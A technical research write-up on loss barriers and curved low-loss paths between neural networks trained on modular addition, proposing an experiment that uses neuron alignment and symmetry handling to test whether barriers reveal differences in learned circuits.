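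Zhao and colleagues describe a later finding that wider networks trained by SGD are more dropout-stable, which would make low-loss paths more common as width increases. They also describe a later, milder condition based on the loss of smaller subnetworks after they have been optimised. A network can meet this condition even if deleting half of its neurons raises the loss sharply at first, as long as training the remaining neurons brings it back down.

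Without such a condition, extra width does not guarantee a path. Şimşek and colleagues mention a counterexample, also by Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which a wide ReLU network has isolated solutions on a particular finite dataset.

Two networks with no spare neurons can compute the same function and still have no zero-loss path between them. Zhao and colleagues prove that the zero-loss weights of certain linear networks with l layers fall into 2^(l−1) separate pieces. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output the input unchanged. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this. But w₁ must pass through zero on any path between them, and at that point the network outputs zero for every input.

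With a second hidden neuron, a path can avoid the barrier. The second neuron is given the incoming weight −1, and then its outgoing weight goes from 0 to −1 while the first neuron's goes from 1 to 0. The output stays correct throughout. The first neuron then no longer affects the output, so the result can be moved into the first position.

### How much spare width trained networks have

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how many neurons trained networks use for addition mod 31. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and the measurements concern the first. They defined the effective number of neurons as

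$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where a_j is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights. If 100 neurons have equally long vectors and the other 156 have zero weights, the result is 100.

The experiments compared ordinary training, using the optimiser Adam with weight decay, with a version that equalises credit between neurons. A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights, which training uses to update them. In ordinary training, some neurons receive little credit, and weight decay shrinks their weights until they hardly contribute. The equalised version rescales every neuron's gradient to the same size without changing the gradient's direction.

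| | Ordinary training | Equalised credit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons (of 256) | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons left after pruning to 90% test accuracy | 65 | 96 |

The last row is more relevant to curved paths than the effective number is. Sager and colleagues removed neurons greedily, one at a time and without retraining, and both networks kept 90% accuracy with fewer than half of their neurons. The effective number is above 128, half of the layer, for both networks, but it measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, and a network can spread its weights over more neurons than it needs.

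A network with 90% accuracy can still have a high loss, so reaching that accuracy does not meet the condition of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Retraining the remaining neurons, which the milder condition allows, would probably lower the loss. Wider layers have much more room. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, pruning to 95% accuracy left 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 with equalised credit, so several circuits of this size would fit side by side.

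The evidence that both training methods produce the same algorithm is fairly good. For each network, Sager and colleagues fitted waves in a+b−c to the logits on the training pairs. These waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Adding the waves of a pizza circuit explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variance, whereas it explained 19 points more for an artificial pizza circuit. However, the waves in a+b−c explained only 57% of the variance in the logits after ordinary training and 42% with equalised credit, so they leave much of what these networks compute undescribed. Yip and colleagues also showed that a pizza circuit can have logits much like those of a clock circuit.

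One of the experiments produced a curved path as a by-product. Sager and colleagues took networks that had grokked under ordinary training and continued with equalised credit. The effective number of neurons rose from 60% of the layer to over 95% within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. A network can therefore change from a small circuit to a widely spread one without ceasing to add correctly. (The experiment tracked accuracy, and the two networks are an earlier and a later stage of one run.)

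These measurements do not directly explain the ten paths between transformers. In a transformer, two circuits side by side need room in the shared embedding and the attention heads as well as in the hidden layers. The embedding probably has enough room, since each frequency takes up two dimensions and two circuits with five frequencies each would occupy 20 of the 128. The attention heads are a tighter constraint because each block has only four. The transformers also normalise their internal vectors, so each circuit would affect the other's scale, and the exact calculation for one hidden layer no longer applies.

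### Inferring mechanisms from curved paths

Finding a low-loss curved path is weak evidence that two networks share a mechanism, as the quadratic paths between image classifiers already showed.

Failure to find a path is also weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the search may have missed a path that exists. Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB, an older method that gradually bends the straight line, on four pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers, and the highest loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. Their own method reached 0.04 on the similar ResNet-18. Even a proof that no path exists would not show that the mechanisms differ. The linear networks with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have no low-loss path between them, although they compute the same function and differ only in two signs that cancel.

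Curved paths are more informative about the shape of the loss. The ten paths are evidence against the idea that every independently trained solution to modular addition sits in its own basin. They also show that a low-loss curve may connect two networks even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

Examining the networks along a path could tell us more about mechanism than knowing that the path exists. A network halfway along might contain both circuits, a single circuit with intermediate phases, or partly memorised answers. All three are compatible with a loss below 0.0015, but a Fourier transform of the weights could help distinguish them. In the path search for modular addition, the embedding moves first, while training adapts the other layers to it. If the two endpoints use different frequencies, most of the change in frequencies should therefore happen early on the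 path.

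## How to test barriers as a detector of mechanism on known circuits

Most of the barriers in the cases so far were calculated from idealised weights, because hardly anyone has interpolated between modular-addition networks after identifying their circuits. The experiment proposed below would supply the missing measurements and test how often a loss barrier that remains after alignment correctly indicates that two networks use different algorithms. It combines published methods, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have carried it out.

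### One architecture for all the circuits

Interpolation requires two networks with the same layout, so the experiment should use one architecture throughout. A one-layer transformer suits this, with learned attention, four heads, 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 ReLU neurons, and no biases or normalisation layers. It can hold a clock circuit, and it can also hold any pizza circuit trained with constant attention once the experimenter sets the queries to zero. With p = 59, the diagnostics and cutoffs of Zhong and colleagues apply unchanged. Gromov's network with squaring neurons is a useful second test because an experimenter can calculate many of its barriers in advance.

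The experimenter should label each network with its algorithm and frequencies before interpolating. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance separate clocks from pizzas imperfectly, so networks for which the two measures give different labels should form a separate group. To find the frequencies a network uses, the experimenter takes a Fourier transform of the embedding, removes each visible frequency in turn and counts the errors. This removal is necessary because a frequency can remain visible in the embedding after it has stopped influencing the answers. As a last check, accuracy should stay close to 100% when the network keeps only the frequencies whose removal caused errors.

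A shared random seed cannot replace these labels. In the training runs released as 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, the same configuration, seed and data split produced two different networks for p = 113. One used the frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44, and the other used those four plus frequency 6. 575-lab attribute the difference to tiny GPU rounding differences that grew over 40,000 training steps. They say the second network lies in a different basin, but do not report a barrier between the two.

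### Pairs with known answers

| Pair | How to obtain it | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised copy | Shuffle one network's neurons and heads and change its internal basis | Yes |
| Spawned pair | Copy a partly trained network, disturb one copy slightly, finish training both | Usually (check the labels) |
| Same frequencies, new phases | Add a constant to all the numbers in the task | Yes |
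| Different frequencies | Multiply all the numbers by a constant, or train from a new seed | Yes |
| Different circuit size | Train one network normally and one with equalised credit | Yes |
| Clock and pizza, same frequencies | Relabel one network to match the other | Disputed |
| Memorising and grokked | Take two checkpoints from one run | No |
| Hand-built weights | Use Gromov's formula | Known by construction |

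The third row needs no new training, because renaming a as a+s, b as b+s and c as c+2s keeps every sum correct. A neuron that responded to cos(wa+φ) now responds to

$$\cos\big(w(a+s)+\varphi\big)=\cos\big(wa+(\varphi+ws)\big),$$

so its frequency is the same and its phase has moved by ws. Multiplying by a constant changes the frequencies and leaves everything else about the circuit as it was. Independently trained networks usually differ in phases, wave heights and the number of frequencies too, so comparing them with relabelled copies would show how much of a barrier comes from the frequencies alone.

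Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, offer a well-controlled way to make the spawned pairs. They train a network up to a chosen time, copy it, add a little noise to one copy, and train both with the same data order, so the noise is the only difference. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a barrier at the end, whereas the same change later did not. In 575-lab's run for p = 113, frequency 34 formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100, but the other three frequencies formed theirs between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. Copies made after the first circle formed but before the last might therefore agree on some frequencies and differ on others.

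The pair with different circuit sizes comes from Sager and colleagues. Their two training methods start from the same weights and arrive at the same Fourier-based algorithm. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, ordinary training produced a circuit of about 332 effective neurons, while training with equalised credit produced one of about 2,046. They also saw the circuit spread out in a transformer with a wide hidden layer.

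A clock and a pizza with three random frequencies each rarely share all of them, but relabelling makes such pairs much easier to find. For p = 59 there are 3,654 sets of three frequencies, and multiplication by a constant sorts them into 126 families of 29 sets. If a clock and a pizza belong to the same family, a relabelling gives them identical frequencies. One pair in 126 should qualify, so 100 clocks and 100 pizzas would yield about 79 matched clock–pizza pairs. The same networks would yield about 39 matched pairs of clocks and 39 of pizzas, which are the right comparison group because they were also trained independently. (Networks with four or more frequencies match much less often.)

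Training the networks would take a moderate amount of compute. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clean circular embeddings, so getting 200 usable networks might take 600 runs. 575-lab needed about 21 minutes per run for p = 113 on one L4 graphics card, so 600 runs would take a little over 200 hours.

Some measurements need no new training. 575-lab released checkpoints saved every 100 epochs, 200 for p = 53 and 400 for p = 113. The p = 113 run passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 136 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017, and its embedding hardly changed after epoch 15,000. Interpolating between its checkpoints at epochs 1,000 and 15,000 would supply the missing measurement of the barrier between a memorising and a grokked network. This pair is useful because nobody disputes that the two networks use different mechanisms.

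Zhong and colleagues also published a trained clock network and a trained pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded both and plotted a group of neurons with frequency 21 from the clock and a group with frequency 17 from the pizza. Anyone who interpolates between the two networks should first check which frequencies they share.

### Matching neurons by frequency and phase

According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a main obstacle to showing that two networks are not linearly connected is that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

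Known circuits reduce this problem because the experimenter knows which neurons do the same job. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list a neuron's input for every pair (a, b) in a square table, here 59 by 59, and apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform. The result has one peak for the wave in a and another for the wave in b. The position of the peaks gives the neuron's frequency, and the complex angle of each peak gives the phase for that input. The experimenter then pairs neurons only within a frequency, choosing the pairing π that makes

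$$\sum_j \cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\varphi_j}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\psi_j}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\varphi_j+\Delta\psi_j}{2}\big)$$

as large as possible, where Δφ_j and Δψ_j are the phase gaps between neuron j and its partner π(j). Each term is the share of the signal that survives at the midpoint in Gromov's network. For ReLU neurons it is only a guide.

If every neuron has a partner with the same frequency and nearly the same phases, any remaining barrier can't be due to a bad neuron order. If the networks share no frequency, the symmetry argument for Gromov's network proves that no order removes the barrier. No such proof exists for the transformer, so there the direct match is only a very good candidate for the best order. The disguised copies have a barrier of exactly zero under the right alignment, so a method that can't find that alignment is not reliable for the other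 pairs.

This kind of matching may also work beyond ordinary modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a single frequency per neuron and aligned phases in networks trained on a generalised version of the task.

The experiment also has to specify which networks an ordering should connect. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two versions of connectivity modulo permutation, meaning after a suitable reordering of neurons:

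- Weak connectivity allows a different ordering for every pair. Network B may need one order to connect with A and another to connect with C.
- Strong connectivity requires one fixed order for each network, with which all the networks in the set connect to one another.

A detector compares two networks at a time, so the test needs only the weak version. The strong version matters for larger claims, such as that all clocks lie in one basin and all pizzas in another. Sharma and colleagues point out that people often misquote the formal conjecture by Entezari and colleagues as the weak version, although the formal conjecture implies the strong version with one extra assumption. As evidence for strong connectivity, they show that aligning two networks to an unrelated third lowers the barrier between them, and lowers it more in wider networks.

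For some known circuits, strong connectivity is easy to test. Suppose a Gromov network uses the same incoming weights for both inputs, so each neuron has only one phase, and every frequency has 100 neurons with evenly spaced phases. If we sort each network's neurons by frequency and then by phase, neurons in the same position differ in phase by less than 3.6° between any two such networks. With this one ordering per network, the midpoint of every pair keeps at least 99.7% of the signal.

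### Why reordering neurons is not enough for transformers

A transformer's function also stays the same under changes that have nothing to do with the order of its hidden neurons. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, note that a network inherits the symmetries of all its parts. For the proposed transformer, with heads of size 32, they are:

| Part | Change that leaves the function intact | Amount of freedom |
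|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Reorder them | 512! orders |
| Hidden neurons | Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing ones by it | 512 numbers |
| Attention heads | Reorder them | 24 orders |
| Queries and keys | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse in each head | 4,096 numbers |
| Values and outputs | The same | 4,096 numbers |
| Internal basis | Multiply all internal vectors by an invertible matrix | 16,384 numbers |

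The last row has the most freedom. Every part of the transformer reads from, and adds to, a running vector of 128 numbers. Multiply everything that writes to this vector by an invertible matrix R, and everything that reads from it by the inverse. The two cancel wherever a part reads the vector:

$$\big(W_{\text{read}}R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,x\big)=W_{\text{read}}\,x.$$

Normalisation layers restrict this freedom. *ARO* (2026) describes the case of RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. R has to be a rotation or a reflection, because only these commute with RMSNorm.

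Setting R = −1 flips the sign of every internal vector but leaves the logits unchanged, so the two versions are copies of one circuit. Halfway between them, all embeddings are zero, as with the sign-flipped permutation networks, and the loss is that of random guessing, here ln 59, or 4.08. Reordering neurons or heads doesn't change the embeddings, so it cannot lower this loss. An experimenter who aligned only the neurons would find the highest barrier of the study here and could wrongly conclude that the two networks use different mechanisms.

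Such symmetries seem to matter in practice, at least for attention, though Lubana and colleagues expected otherwise. Tran and colleagues gave several copies of a transformer a new first attention layer, trained only that layer, and then aligned the copies. Matching the heads and fitting the invertible matrices inside them cut the barrier to between 7 and 12% of its original height. Matching the heads alone left most of the barrier.

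They also review a theorem that says the three attention rows of the table cover, apart from exceptional cases, every change that preserves the function of a standard attention layer. A pizza with its queries set to zero is an exception because the theorem requires full-rank query matrices. Its attention weights are equal, so only the sum of the heads' contributions matters, and the experimenter can divide that sum among the heads in any way. A pizza therefore has many more equivalent versions than a clock, and the barrier should be the lowest one found among them.

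Hidden neurons should be aligned before the internal bases. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that the neurons' activations do not depend on the internal basis, and the cancellation above extends this to any invertible R. Matching by frequency and phase uses only these activations, so it works before the two bases are aligned.

The next step is to find the basis change that brings the remaining weights closest together. It can start with rotations and reflections, because weight decay favours small weights, and the versions of a network with the smallest total squared weight differ only by these. If X_A and X_B collect, column by column, all the weights that touch the internal vector, the best such matrix has a closed formula:

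$$R=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where } U\Sigma V^{\top}\ \text{is the singular value decomposition of } X_AX_B^{\top}.$$

The last step is to order the heads. Tran and colleagues use a fast matching method, and the order it chose ranked on average between about second and fifth of the 24 possible orders. With only four heads, the experimenter can try all 24 and repeat the basis step for each.

### What to measure

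For each pair, the experimenter computes the loss, the error rate and the loss after logit rescaling on all 3,481 inputs, before and after alignment. Tran and colleagues evaluated each line at 25 evenly spaced points, as did Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) in *BUMP*. Testing only the midpoint is not enough because it can miss changes elsewhere on the line. In *BUMP*, the accuracy of aligned image classifiers rose slightly near both ends of the line before falling towards the middle. At 16 times the normal width, the gain was about 0.18 percentage points a tenth of the way along.

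The rescaling constant should be chosen to minimise the loss separately at every point on the path, including the trained networks at the two ends. Otherwise, only the networks between them would be corrected. For the memorising and grokked checkpoints, training and held-out pairs need separate loss curves.

Measuring barriers at widths from 128 to 2,048 hidden neurons would show whether they disappear when circuits have more neurons available. At each width, the networks should be trained from many random seeds. Pairs that share a network are not independent, so error bars should come from resampling networks instead of pairs.

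The main rival explanation for any barrier is the distance between the two networks' weights. Kwok and colleagues recorded this distance for each pair and found that it tracked the barrier closely in some settings but not in general. As a different control, Kiss and colleagues moved a wide image classifier towards a random point as far away as the other trained network, and its accuracy barely changed. The proposed experiment should include both the distance measurement and the random-point control.

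### Scoring the alarms

A pair raises an alarm if its barrier after alignment exceeds a threshold. The experimenter should fix the threshold in advance, for example at the level that 95% of the disguised copies stay below. Suppose that 100 pairs have different mechanisms and 400 have the same one. All the counts in this example are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanisms | 90 true alarms | 10 missed differences |
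| Same mechanism | 120 false alarms | 280 correct silences |

In this example, the detector finds 90% of the pairs whose mechanisms differ. But only 90 of the 210 pairs with a barrier (43%) have different mechanisms, so the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms often fails. Inferring a shared mechanism from the absence of a barrier is much more reliable, since 280 of the 290 pairs without one (97%) share a mechanism.

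These percentages depend on the mix of pairs. With equal numbers of both kinds and the same error rates, 75% of the alarms would be correct. Results should therefore include both error rates and the number of false alarms from each type of pair. If 110 of the 120 false alarms came from pairs with different frequencies, logit rescaling might remove most of them. If it reduced the false alarms to 20 and the correct ones to 80, 80% of the alarms would be correct.

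Another useful score, which needs no threshold, is how often a randomly drawn pair of networks with different mechanisms has a higher barrier than a randomly drawn pair with the same mechanism. A detector no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Computing the same score for the distance between the weights would show whether the barrier detects differences in mechanism any better than that distance does.

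The disputed pairs require two sets of scores, one that counts clock and pizza as different mechanisms and one that counts them as the same. Anyone who regards the frequencies as part of the mechanism needs a third set, which counts pairs with different frequencies as having different mechanisms.

### Would the result apply to large models?

The most serious objection is that a detector may work on modular addition but fail elsewhere, or fail on modular addition but work elsewhere. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* lists several limits of such experiments, including noise-free data and an unusually small training share of 50%. Scale may also matter. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole transformers from new starting weights, aligned networks were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, barriers remained for every head order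 and seed they tried. A detector that flags nearly every pair of large models is of little use, even if it works well at p = 59.

Large models also lack the properties that make this test possible. Nobody can sort their neurons by frequency and phase, and each model contains many circuits, so two models may share some mechanisms and differ in others.

The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. Frequent false alarms on fully understood networks would refute the general claim that a barrier implies different mechanisms, and anyone relying on that claim for a large model would need separate evidence that it holds there. But false alarms in narrow networks could come from limited capacity, a constraint that larger models do not share. This is another reason to vary the width.

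| Result after alignment | What it would show about known circuits | What it would mean for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers only between different algorithms | Both inferences hold here | Worth testing on larger models, but no proof |
| Barriers between different frequencies that disappear after rescaling | The ordinary loss confuses smaller logits with a different mechanism | Rescale before interpreting a barrier |
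| Barriers between different frequencies that survive rescaling at every width | Barriers respond to features as well as algorithms | A barrier alone is weak evidence of a different algorithm |
| No barrier between clock and pizza, but one between memorising and grokked networks | Either the detector misses small differences or the two circuits are nearly the same | A missing barrier may hide a small difference |
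| No barrier between memorising and grokked networks on training data | Low training loss along the line does not imply a shared mechanism | Measure held-out loss as well |
| Barriers that shrink steadily with width | They reflect crowded neurons more than mechanism | Depends on how much spare width the models have |
| Distance between weights scores as well as the barrier | Interpolation adds little information | Compare with distance before crediting the barrier |
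| Barriers between disguised copies | The alignment has failed, so the other barriers cannot be interpreted | None |
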